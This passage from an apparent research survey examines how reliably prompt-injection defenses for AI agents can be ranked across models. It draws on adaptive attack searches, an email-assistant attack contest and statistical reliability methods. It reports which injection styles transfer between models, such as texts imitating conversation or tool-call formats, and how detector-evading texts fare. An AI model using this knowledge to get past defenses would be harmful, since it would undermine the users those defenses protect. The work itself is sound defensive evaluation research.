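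The broad order of the seven models stayed the same with all four attackers, though close pairs such as Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash changed places. Kurakin and colleagues ranked models, not defenses added to them, but the same problem arises when a company compares defenses across papers. A defense tested by a weak attacker may look better than one tested by a strong attacker. Readers usually can't correct for this, because most researchers withhold their attack code or attacker models for fear of misuse.

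### Whether attacks transfer between models

Searching for attacks separately on each model would matter less if an attack that beat a defense on one model also beat it on others. Two studies differ greatly on whether attacks transfer this way.

Zhang and colleagues took the pages that had compromised the Qwen web agent in at least two of three runs, then tried them on agents driven by Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. The defense stayed the same, and the attacker made no further changes. The pages succeeded in over 80% of runs in all 42 combinations of defense, new model and agent type.

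In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) computed a much lower rate from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which teams attacked an email assistant. Each level of the contest ran on two models with the same defense. When a team submitted a text to both models and it succeeded on one, it also succeeded on the other in 44 of 307 cases (14.3%). This count includes a pair of submissions twice if both succeeded, and counting each pair once gives 7.7%.

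Selection explains part of the gap. The web-agent figures exclude pages on which the defense had mostly worked. Even if the attacks on all those pages had failed against the new models, the attack success rate would still be at least 61% in all 42 combinations. Requiring two successes out of three also removed attacks that had succeeded by luck, which the contest data may include. Contest teams chose which texts to resubmit, and it isn't clear whether that raised or lowered the rate.

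The defenses differed too. Without any defense, these pages succeeded against the new agents in 82% to nearly 100% of runs, and most of the web defenses barely changed that. In the contest, the transfer rate was 4.5% under spotlighting and 38.9% under a defense that used a language model as a judge. The email assistant also had instructions not to obey text in emails. When Russinovich replayed winning contest texts on gpt-oss-20b, removing those instructions raised the success rate from 7.0% to 25.4%.

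The type of attack probably matters most. A pop-up that asks for a routine click could fool almost any agent trying to finish its task. Many of the transferred pages may not have been adapted, because the search began with the standard page and stopped at the first success. The contest attacks had to make an assistant send an email that its user never asked for, and many teams had tailored their texts to particular detectors. In the replay, texts that imitated the format of a conversation or tool call succeeded 10% to 30% of the time, depending on the type and model, while texts disguised to evade detectors succeeded about 0.4% of the time.

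Neither study shows whether the order of defenses stays the same across language models. The web-agent study tested each defense on a different set of 133 to 180 pages, and the contest data include only texts that teams chose to submit twice.

### Whether adaptive testing makes rankings more stable

Adaptive attacks could make a ranking more stable across models by exposing defenses that only recognize familiar wording, and the results on Gemini, Llama and Meta-SecAlign are consistent with this. The results in *CounterSteer* suggest the opposite. The paper compares five defenses on two models, first with fixed AgentDojo attacks and then with the attacker from *AutoDojo*, which rewrites each injection over six rounds. Three of the five defenses work inside the model. CounterSteer adjusts the model's internal activations as it reads tool output, AGRI steers the model's reasoning when a probe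 detects an injection, and CachePrune edits the model's stored representation of the text.

| Defense | gpt-oss-20b, fixed | Adaptive | Qwen3-30B, fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 16.6% | 0.6% | 36.0% |
| AGRI | 6.2% | 14.3% | 10.0% | 41.1% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 17.5% | 7.2% | 18.8% |
| PromptGuard | 20.5% | 52.7% | 22.8% | 67.0% |
| CachePrune | 21.6% | 30.5% | 35.6% | 55.8% |

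Kendall's tau between the two models' defense rankings falls from 0.80 with fixed attacks to 0.40 with adaptive ones. The three pairs that switch order under adaptive attacks are all among PIGuard, AGRI and CounterSteer, which are within 3.2 points of each other on gpt-oss-20b. Each adaptive score is an average over 36 combinations of environment, attacker goal and injection point, so that gap equals about one combination. On Qwen3-30B, CounterSteer leads the other two by at least 17 points. All three defenses beat PromptGuard and CachePrune on both models under both kinds of attack.

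Adaptive testing therefore doesn't reliably make a full ranking more stable. It removes false ties between defenses that all looked perfect, but it creates near-ties among defenses that all fail, and those small differences can easily reverse on another model. The division into stronger and weaker groups is more dependable. It also matters more to a company, which gains little from knowing whether a defense fails 95% or 99% of the time. Spotlighting's result on GPT-5 Mini shows that even the groups can change with the model, at least when the attacker has a limited budget.

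Adaptive attacks can also reverse an order of defenses that is the same on two models. With fixed attacks, PromptGuard has a lower ASR than CachePrune on both gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. With adaptive attacks, CachePrune has the lower ASR on both, by 22 and 11 points respectively. A researcher with only the fixed results would find the same order on both models, but that order would be wrong for an attacker who adapts.

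## How much of a ranking comes from models, attacks and chance

A published ranking of defenses reflects real differences between them, but also the choice of model and attacks, and chance. Researchers separate these influences by repeating a measurement and changing one thing at a time. The simplest repetition changes only details that should not affect the result.

### Settings that should not affect the result

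Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, tried this on Agent Security Bench, a benchmark of attacks on agents. In each of its 400 test cases, the agent has two harmless tools and one that belongs to the attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool.

The benchmark's software stores tool names in a Python set, whose order depends on a number called the hash seed. Python normally draws a new seed each time the program starts, so the agent may see the attacker's tool first in one run and last in another. Bounite and Iklassov call such details content-free state because they carry no information about the agent, the attack or the defense.

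Seven open-weight models ran on servers set up to be deterministic. In repeated runs with the same seed, every model gave the same result on all 400 cases. A new seed changed 14.2% of the results for Llama-3.1-8B on average, and 2.3% to 9.5% for the other six models. Many of these changes canceled out, so no model's ASR varied by more than 5 points across seeds.

Fixing the order of the tools makes reruns agree, but it can bias the ASR. Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR of 48.2% with the tools in alphabetical order and 29.5% in reverse order. Alphabetical order lists the attackers' tools first because their names start with a capital letter, and the sort puts capitals before the lowercase names of the harmless tools. Llama-3.1-8B's ASR differed from Mistral-Nemo-12B's by 0.4 points in reverse order but was 12.6 points higher in alphabetical order.

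Most comparisons of defenses use commercial models that run on a provider's servers, where researchers have less control. Repeating a run exactly changed 13.8% of the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Variation of this size matters because many reported effects are small. According to Bounite and Iklassov, the original Agent Security Bench paper reported a single value for each of 39 effects, covering three prompt defenses on 13 models. The median effect was 2.75 points, and 32 were no larger than 5 points. The variation was measured on different models, so the comparison is rough, but a new seed might have reversed many of these small effects.

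### Finding a small effect by averaging

On Llama-3.1-8B, the sandwich defense lowered the ASR by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 points with another. The undefended ASR had a standard deviation of 2.1 points across seeds. If the defended ASR varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so neither result is distinguishable from zero.

Bounite and Iklassov replaced the seed with a random key, from which the software computes a separate shuffle of the tools for each test case. They ran the agent with and without the defense under the same eight keys. For each key and test case, both versions received the tools in the same order, so any advantage an order gave the attacker canceled out of the comparison.

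The defense lowered the ASR by an average of 4.6 points. Because this analysis reused earlier runs, the researchers wrote down a plan for a second test, then ran the test with eight new keys. The ASR fell with all eight, by an average of 4.8 points (p = 0.016 after correction for testing two models). On Qwen3.5-9B, the same test showed a nonsignificant increase of 0.3 points.

Averaging therefore made an ambiguous result on one model clear. The two models still disagreed, and using more keys would only make the estimate of the 5-point difference between them more precise.

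Some errors don't average out. When the researchers added delimiters, Mistral-Nemo-12B's software rejected 71 of the 400 cases because it couldn't process the message format. The benchmark counted each rejected case as a failed attack, which gave an ASR of 30.0%, close to the 30.5% without a defense. On the 320 cases that worked in every run, delimiters raised the ASR from 30.3% to 35.6%.

Guards that use a language model are also sensitive to the order of evidence. Bounite and Iklassov asked seven models to approve or block 98 proposed tool calls, and shuffled the evidence without changing its content. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed its decision on 7% of the calls, and the other six models did so on 17% to 91%. A test that presents each request's evidence in only one order may therefore not accurately predict how such a guard will behave when an agent or attacker arranges the evidence differently.

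### Repeating a search for attacks

An adaptive attack adds another source of chance, because a second search may find different attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured this for seven defenses against jailbreaks, using two older chat models rather than agents. For each defense, an automated search looked for prompts that would make the model produce 100 kinds of harmful content. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the whole search three times, each from a new random starting point.

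On undefended Vicuna-7B, the attacks succeeded in 74% of attempts. The correlation between the results of two searches averaged 0.62, where 1 would mean that both succeeded on exactly the same requests. At that success rate, a correlation of 0.62 implies that about 15 of the 100 requests succeeded in one search and failed in the other. With a defense in place, the correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.65.

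Most of this variation came from the search. When the grading model judged the same text twice, its judgments had a correlation of 0.93. The chat model also added some variation, since 6.3% of its responses changed when it reran the same prompt, even at settings meant to remove randomness.

Three searches were enough to identify the best defense on Vicuna. A guard model cut the attack success rate to 3%, and a defense that queries the model with several altered copies of each prompt cut it to 65%. The other five defenses left it at 72% to 75%, about the same as with no defense, so their order means little.

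Results on the second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, show that a small number of searches can mislead. Only about 15 of the 100 requests succeeded without a defense. Alotaibi and Ahmed first ran two searches, and the correlation of 0.50 between them seemed to confirm one of their conclusions from Vicuna. A third search correlated with those two at only 0.24 and 0.17, so the results no longer supported that conclusion.

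Requests also differ greatly in difficulty. After accounting for the defense, Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute 69% of the variation in attack success on Vicuna to which request the attacker was pursuing. ASRs from different sets of requests can therefore be hard to compare. The differences matter much less when every defense faces the same requests, because a hard request is then hard for all of them.

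### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory combines these sources of variation in one calculation. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on measuring behavior. An exam score, for example, depends on the student, the questions and the examiner. Researchers can use the theory to estimate how much each contributes to the variation in scores, and then predict how reliable the ranking of students would be with more questions or examiners.

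The user of the theory first has to decide what to rank and which conditions the ranking should survive. The generalizability coefficient is then

true variance / (true variance + error variance).

The true variance is the variance across students of each student's average score over all possible questions and examiners. The error variance includes only what can change the ranking, so it counts an examiner's favoring some students over others but not a strict examiner's taking five points off everyone. The coefficient equals the squared correlation between the observed scores and these averages, so 1 means the ranking is perfectly repeatable and 0 means it is pure noise.

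Hardy and colleagues applied the theory to 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from the Harbor Index. The benchmarks test whether agents complete tasks such as fixing software or booking flights. Hardy and colleagues ranked models and treated scaffolds as one of the conditions, so their results apply to defenses only by analogy.

They calculated the coefficient for two kinds of ranking on the nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. One ranks fixed systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold. The other ranks the underlying models and should hold whichever scaffold a developer uses. The table shows five of the nine benchmarks.

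| Benchmark | Fixed systems | Underlying models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| USACO | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all nine, the coefficient was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed systems and 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models. Both ranges come from the same runs, but they differ because the fit between a model and a scaffold counts as true variance when ranking systems and as error when ranking models.

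The last column assumes an unlimited number of similar tasks. The extra tasks would raise the coefficient for models by at most about 0.10, because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. With more tasks, we could measure the same few pairs of model and scaffold more precisely, but we still wouldn't know how the models would perform in other scaffolds.

Using more benchmarks helped more than adding tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that, for a ranking meant to cover many kinds of agent tasks, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the coefficient from 0.44 to 0.75.

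They also point out that reliability depends on which models are ranked. If the models are about equally good, the true variance is small and the coefficient is low, even on a well-designed benchmark. The estimates for single benchmarks are also imprecise, because two or three scaffolds give little information about scaffolds in general.

### The formula for defenses

The same formula can be applied to defenses, with defenses in the place of models and models in the place of scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues didn't do this, and the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose every defense faces the same n attacks on the same m models. The coefficient is

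V(D) / [V(D) + V(DM)/m + V(DI)/n + V(e)/(mn)].

All four variances are in squared log-odds:

- V(D) is the variance of the defenses' main effects.
- V(DM) is the variance of the defense-by-model interaction.
- V(DI) is the variance of the defense-by-attack interaction, which arises when a defense is better against some attacks than others.
- V(e) is everything else, including the chance outcome of each run.

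Each model's vulnerability and each attack's difficulty cancel out in the formula. V(DM)/m shrinks only with more models, and V(DI)/n only with more attacks.

Suppose V(D) is 0.30, V(DM) is 0.30 and V(DI) is 0.20. For V(e), the usual value in this kind of model is π²/3, or 3.29. With 500 attacks on one model, the coefficient is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.0004 + 0.0066) = 0.49.

The table gives the result for other designs. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the coefficient also determines how many pairs of defenses the test would rank correctly by their true averages.

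| Models | Attacks per model | Coefficient | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.49 | 75% |
| 2 | 500 | 0.66 | 80% |
| 2 | unlimited | 0.67 | 80% |
| 5 | 500 | 0.83 | 86% |
| 10 | 500 | 0.91 | 90% |
| 10 | 50 | 0.88 | 89% |

With two models, running unlimited attacks is barely better than running 500. The designs in the first and last rows both use 500 runs per defense, but spreading those runs over ten models raises the coefficient from 0.49 to 0.88. This assumes the ten models are a varied sample of the models that matter, and ten versions from one developer would probably help less.

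For a company that will use only one model, V(DM) moves from the error to the true variance:

(0.30 + 0.30) / (0.30 + 0.30 + 3.49/500) = 0.99.

The same 500 runs thus give a ranking with a reliability of 0.99 for that model and 0.49 for models in general.

The value of 3.29 for V(e) is too low when attacks rarely succeed. The log-odds of an ASR measured from n attacks has a sampling variance of roughly 1 / (n × p × (1 − p)), where p is the true rate, which makes V(e) about 101 at an ASR of 1%. With 500 attacks, this lowers the coefficient from 0.99 to 0.75 for the company's own model and from 0.49 to 0.37 for models in general.

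Adaptive attacks also change the formula. The attacker writes different texts for each defense, so attack difficulty no longer cancels out. The luck of each search also affects every attack it produces, so more attacks from the same search won't average out that luck. Researchers would have to repeat the search, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did.

### Estimates from published comparisons

The choice of equal values for V(D) and V(DM) was arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. Some published comparisons cover enough models to estimate both values roughly. Bounite and Iklassov tested three prompt defenses on six of their models, using the 400 cases from Agent Security Bench. The defenses were instructional prevention, which wraps the user's task in a warning; delimiters, which put markers around the task; and sandwiching. The table shows the change in attack success rate (ASR) in percentage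 points, averaged over two seeds.

| Model | Instructional prevention | Sandwiching | Delimiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −25.7 | −0.3 | +5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −22.1 | −3.2 | −13.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −9.3 | +0.2 | −8.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | −3.7 | −2.6 | +19.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.8 | −17.3 | −14.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +2.7 | +0.2 | +2.1 |

Instructional prevention ranks first on four models and last on the other two. The average Kendall's tau between models is −0.07, so the order on one model does not help predict the order on another.

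The largest reversal, between instructional prevention and sandwiching, is also some of the strongest evidence that two defenses can swap ranks across models. Instructional prevention is better by 25 points on Mistral-Nemo-12B, but sandwiching is better by 19 points on Qwen3-32B. Changing the seed moved each defense's effect on each model by at most 2.5 points, so the seed is unlikely to explain the reversal.

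Bounite and Iklassov also applied a stricter test, which accepts an effect only if it would keep its sign even if every result that changed with the seed went against it. Five of the 18 effects in the table passed. Three were the reductions from instructional prevention on Mistral-Nemo-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The other two came from delimiters, a reduction on Qwen3.5-9B and an increase on Qwen3-8B. Sandwiching on Qwen3-32B failed the test, although its effect was several times larger than the variation in the undefended ASR across seeds.

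Part of the interaction comes from whether the agents act at all, because the benchmark counts an inactive agent as safe. With delimiters, Qwen3.5-9B's tool use fell from 81% of cases to 44%, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 50% to 83%. In the cases where Qwen3.5-9B did use a tool, delimiters did not lower the attack success rate, which was 26.0% with them and 24.5% without a defense.

Inaction explains only part of the pattern. Of the attacks that instructional prevention stopped on Mistral-Nemo-12B, 69% ended without any tool call. But the attack success rate also fell from 32.8% to 11.9% among cases where the agent did act. Sandwiching stopped attacks on Qwen3-32B without making the agent inactive.

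The same calculation is possible for two comparisons from earlier sections, the test of four prompts against task tampering on five models and the automated search that Nasr and colleagues ran against seven defenses on four models. The coefficients below are for a ranking from a single model, with any departure from the common order counted as error. They are calculated in percentage points because some ASRs in the search reached 100%, which has no finite log-odds.

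| Comparison | Defenses | Models | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts against task tampering | 4 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.48 to 0.99 |
| Automated search | 7 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.28 to 0.91 |
| Automated search, without PIGuard | 6 | 4 | 0.17 | 0 to 0.73 |
| Prompts on Agent Security Bench | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 to 0.84 |

The estimates range from a reliable ranking to no ranking at all. For the three prompts on Agent Security Bench, the average differences between defenses are no larger than the interaction would produce by chance, so the best estimate of V(D) is zero. However, all four intervals are wide and overlap.

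In the automated search, the ranking looks fairly reliable largely because it includes PIGuard, which was far better than most of its rivals. Among the other six defenses, the coefficient is 0.17. A study would need about three models to reach a coefficient of 0.8 with PIGuard in the ranking, and about 19 without it. A single model may therefore be enough to identify an outstanding defense, but not to rank the rest.

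The two comparisons differ in ways that could explain the gap between 0.83 and 0. The task-tampering comparison used large recent models, while Agent Security Bench used open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, some of which often failed to use tools. The attacks and prompts also differed. Running both sets of prompts on both groups of models would show which difference matters.

### Small averages can hide large interactions

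A factor can matter even if it explains only a small share of the variation in a study's results. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and in three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. The study varied scaffolds rather than defenses, so it is another analogy.

The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts for several copies of the model and then combines their answers.

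Much larger changes in individual models can cancel out in these averages. On the benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8 points on the same questions. The average change is an increase of just 1 point, so a table of main effects would show almost nothing for this pair, even though the gap between the two models moved by 35.6 points.

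Gringras traced part of the scaffold's effect to the format of the questions. When map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the copies of the model answered an open-ended question instead. Defenses could have similar side effects. For example, a filter that deletes part of a tool's output changes the task as well as removing the attack, and this may affect models differently.

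Gringras also estimated the generalizability coefficient of a single overall safety score at 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be anywhere from useless to very good. Six models and four benchmarks are too few to estimate the coefficient precisely, even with 60,000 responses, and most comparisons of defenses use fewer than six models.

It takes much less data to show that an interaction exists than to estimate how reliable a ranking is. The usual method is to fit one statistical model without the interaction and one with it, then compare how well they predict the results. Sakib and colleagues did this using 6,830 attack attempts on 13 language models, with the same malicious text placed either in a tool's output or in its description. Both statistical models accounted for the language model, the text's location, the environment and the attacker's goal, but only the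 second let the effect of location differ between language models.

The paper's main text reports a likelihood-ratio statistic of 1036.4 on 12 degrees of freedom, but its appendix reports 1351.5 on 26 for the same result. Degrees of freedom count the extra parameters in the larger statistical model. With thirteen language models and two locations, there should be (13 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 12, so the main text's version is more plausible. Both statistics are far above the values expected without an interaction, about 12 and 26, so the conclusion is the same either way.

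In the raw results, moving the text from the output to the description raised the ASR of Gemini-3-Flash from 8.8% to 74.6% and lowered that of GPT-4.1 from 54.9% to 6.8%. Sakib and colleagues report an even larger interaction between language models and attackers' goals. The equivalent test for defenses would check whether a defense-by-model term improves the prediction of individual attack results. A significant result wouldn't prove that any ranks reverse.

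Most of this study compares undefended models, but a smaller part tests three defenses in AgentDojo's banking environment and combines the results from three models. The location of the attack clearly affected those results too.

| Defense | ASR, text in tool output | ASR, text in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% |
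| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Repeating the request beat spotlighting by 7 points when the attack text was in a tool's output. When it was in a description, the two were less than a point apart and neither did better than no defense. The tool filter blocked every attack in both places but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

A ranking may therefore also change with the location of the attack. Location would add its own interaction term to the formula, divided by the number of locations tested. Most of the defense comparisons described so far put the malicious text in one kind of place, and testing more attacks or models would not reduce that part of the error.

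## Item response models: separating attack difficulty from defense strength

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on both how hard the attacks are to resist and how well the agent resists them. A weak defense facing crude attacks can have a lower ASR than a strong defense facing subtle ones. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In agent security, the attacks are the questions and the agents are the test-takers.

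### The two-parameter model

In the version that most AI researchers use, the probability that an agent resists an attack is

P(resist) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of a(θ − b), which turns log-odds into a probability.

- θ (theta) is the agent's strength.
- b is the attack's difficulty, meaning the strength an agent needs to resist it half the time.
- a is the attack's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of resisting rises as strength passes b.

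If a is 1, an agent whose strength is one unit above the attack's difficulty resists 73% of the time, and an agent one unit below resists 27%. If a is 3, the figures are 95% and 5%. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and software usually puts it at the average strength of the test-takers.

Software estimates all these values from a table of results with one row per agent and one column per attack, and the table can have gaps. Suppose two agents both have a strength of 1, but one faced only attacks of difficulty 0 and the other only attacks of difficulty 2. With a at 1, the first resists 73% of its attacks and the second 27%. If enough other agents faced both sets, their results can show that the second set was harder, and the software can correct for it. In simulations, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that simple averages can be badly wrong when a table has many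 gaps and its items differ in difficulty.

### Adding a defense

To apply the formula to defenses, split the agent's strength into three parts:

P(resist) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ + δ + γ − b))).

Now θ is the strength of the underlying model with no defense, δ (delta) is the average strength the defense adds, and γ (gamma) is the extra gain or loss when this defense runs on this model. This equation applies item response theory, but it is not an established method for testing defenses. It has the same structure as the earlier equation for attack success, except that the signs are reversed and each attack has its own difficulty.

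Defense A beats defense B on a model when A's δ + γ is larger than B's. The ranking is therefore stable if γ varies little compared with the differences in δ.

### Equal gains that look unequal

In this example, one attack has a = 1 and b = 1, and a defense has δ = 1.5 and no interaction. The table shows how often two models resist the attack.

| | Weak model (θ = 0) | Strong model (θ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
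| No defense | 27% | 88% |
| With the defense | 62% | 97% |
| Gain in percentage points | 35 | 9 |
| Share of successful attacks eliminated | 48% | 75% |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The defense adds the same strength to both models but appears to help the weak model more in percentage points and the strong model more in relative terms. Unequal percentage gains alone therefore don't prove an interaction between the defense and the model.

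Comparing log-odds works for a single attack, but not always for an ASR that averages over easy and hard attacks. Suppose half the attacks have a difficulty of −1 and half have a difficulty of 3. The same defense then improves the log-odds of the average by 0.66 on the weak model and 1.22 on the strong one. An analyst with only the average ASRs could report an interaction that doesn't exist. Fitting the item response model to the result of each attack avoids this error.

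Some patterns point to an interaction on any scale. If γ is zero and each defense has a single strength against all attacks, the stronger defense is more likely to resist each attack on every model, so a true rank reversal on the same attacks is impossible. Two models with nearly the same ASR before a defense is added should also have nearly the same ASR afterward. In the comparison of prompts against task tampering, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at similar ASRs, but the generic trust prompt helped Sonnet 4.5 far more. One value of δ could produce both results only if the attack difficulties were clustered in an unusual way.

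### A precedent from coding agents

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) fits a model with the same three parts to coding agents, with scaffolds in place of defenses. One dataset contains 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. The other contains 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks. The table shows how much of the variance in agents' ability comes from the language model, the scaffold and their particular pairing.

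| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |

In the crossed runs, every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold has at least two models. The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so the data cannot separate those models' contributions from the scaffold's. A table of defenses has the same weakness if each paper tests its own defense on a model it chose.

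Bulut concludes that adding the model's and the scaffold's contributions is a good approximation, because their pairing accounts for only 4% to 5% of the variance in crossed runs. When two models ran in the same two scaffolds, their order changed between scaffolds in only 2 of 15 comparisons, and the gaps were small in both.

That is reassuring for ranking models, but defenses correspond to scaffolds here. The other shares of the variance look small because the models differ so much. The reliability of a scaffold ranking depends on the pairing's variance relative to the scaffold's, and by that measure the interaction is large. A ranking of scaffolds from a single model would have a generalizability coefficient of about 0.73 on the crossed SWE-bench runs and 0.56 on the crossed Terminal-Bench runs. Two models would then agree on the order of two scaffolds only about 70% to 75% of the time.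 For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with EPAM's agent, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with that agent, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds.

These coefficients probably overstate the interaction, since the pairing term also includes chance differences between runs and unrecorded changes in scaffold versions. They are also so imprecise that the scaffold's share in the crossed SWE-bench runs could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

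Bad data can also look like an interaction. Two SWE-bench runs had corrupted result files that marked most or all tasks as failures. Including those runs raised the pairing variance from 0.29 to 1.67. Agent Security Bench counted rejected messages as failed attacks, which could distort a comparison of defenses in the same way.

Bulut's simulations suggest how well such a fit could predict a defense's performance on a model it hasn't been tested on. With 15 models and six scaffolds, predictions for untested pairings were off by about 5 percentage points when the pairing term had a standard deviation of 0.3, and by 14 to 15 points when the standard deviation was 1.0. Testing a larger share of the pairings improved the predictions, but adding tasks helped little.

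### Whether one number can describe safety

Both formulas assume that one strength governs an agent's response to every attack. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested a similar assumption on chat models. They collected responses from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items, covering harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and truthfulness. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave every language model eight strengths. Then they used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data to find how many underlying traits could account for the correlations between the eight strengths.

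A single factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness correlated with contextual harm (0.65) but hardly at all with truthfulness (0.01).

The evidence against a single factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Some statistical criteria favored two factors and others three, and a separate analysis of the individual items also rejected a single trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that language models don't meet the assumptions of factor analysis at all. For this reason, that study used only total scores when it gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality.

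With so few test-takers, the estimates for individual items were also unstable. If an item splits the models perfectly into strong and weak, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore added prior distributions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values. To check the effect, they split the models in half, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and measured the discrimination of those items again in the other. The items kept 28% of their discrimination on the AdvBench benchmark and 38% on HarmBench without the priors, and 68% and 76% with them.

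None of the eight benchmarks tests prompt injection or added defenses, so the three factors may not apply to agents. But if resistance to attacks also has several dimensions, a ranking of defenses could reverse between models even without a defense-by-model interaction. Suppose half of all attacks give the agent a command and half make a false claim, all with a = 1 and b = 0. Defense A adds 2 units of strength against commands and none against false claims, and defense B does the opposite. Model X has a strength of 0 against commands and 2 against false claims, and model Y has the reverse.

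| | ASR on model X | ASR on model Y |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 31% | 31% |
| Defense A | 12% | 26% |
| Defense B | 26% | 12% |

Each defense adds the same strengths to both models but ranks first on the model whose weakness it covers. A formula with only one strength would attribute this reversal to γ, and a company would see no way to predict it. With two strengths, the company could test the undefended model on each type of attack and choose the defense that covers its weakness.

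*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests whether two benchmarks measure the same thing by fitting their results twice, first with one strength per language model across both benchmarks and then with a separate strength for each benchmark. If the second fit is clearly better, the benchmarks measure different things. Researchers could run the same check on attacks in tool outputs and attacks in tool descriptions, since moving text from one to the other raised some models' ASRs and lowered others'.

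A single score can also combine measures that work against each other. Models that did well on two benchmarks of harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged the three, 25 well-chosen items reproduced the resulting model ranking with a correlation of 0.79. After they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that all three measured strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed score is more consistent, but it ranks models by how much they refuse, not by how useful or safe they are. Averaging ASR and false alarms would create the same problem for defenses, because a filter can improve one by worsening the other.

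### Testing with fewer attacks

Once researchers know the difficulty of each item, they can test a new model adaptively. After every response, the software updates its estimate of the model's strength and picks the most informative remaining item, usually one the model has about an even chance of passing. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tested this approach on six safety benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models on each. They used most of the models to estimate the items' parameters, then ranked ten others.

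On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 items were enough to reproduce the full ranking with a correlation above 0.90. On three other benchmarks, adaptive testing reached that level with 80% to 95% fewer items. On HarmBench, it did no better than choosing items at random. It did worse than random on SafetyBench, where about 556 random items reached 0.90 and adaptive testing still fell short after 3,000.

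Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had more success with HarmBench. On that benchmark and two others, ten adaptive items estimated a model's full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. The two studies used different models, and one measured success by the order of models while the other used the size of the score error. Neither involved agents. Bulut's results cover agents, but for coding rather than security. In those results, 25 adaptive tasks recovered agents' abilities with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.95 for 25 random tasks.

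Cheaper tests would help compare defenses, because the money saved on attacks could pay for testing more models. But the attack difficulties would have to be estimated on defended agents. A detector that recognizes familiar wording makes crude attacks easy to resist and leaves subtle ones as hard as before, so difficulties estimated on undefended models would skew the adaptive test's results. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that item parameters are specific to the group of models tested.

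They also assume that each benchmark measures a single trait, and they list this as a limitation. They suggest that a model might refuse direct harmful requests yet be vulnerable to prompt injection. A study that ranks models on one benchmark at a time can't detect this difference.

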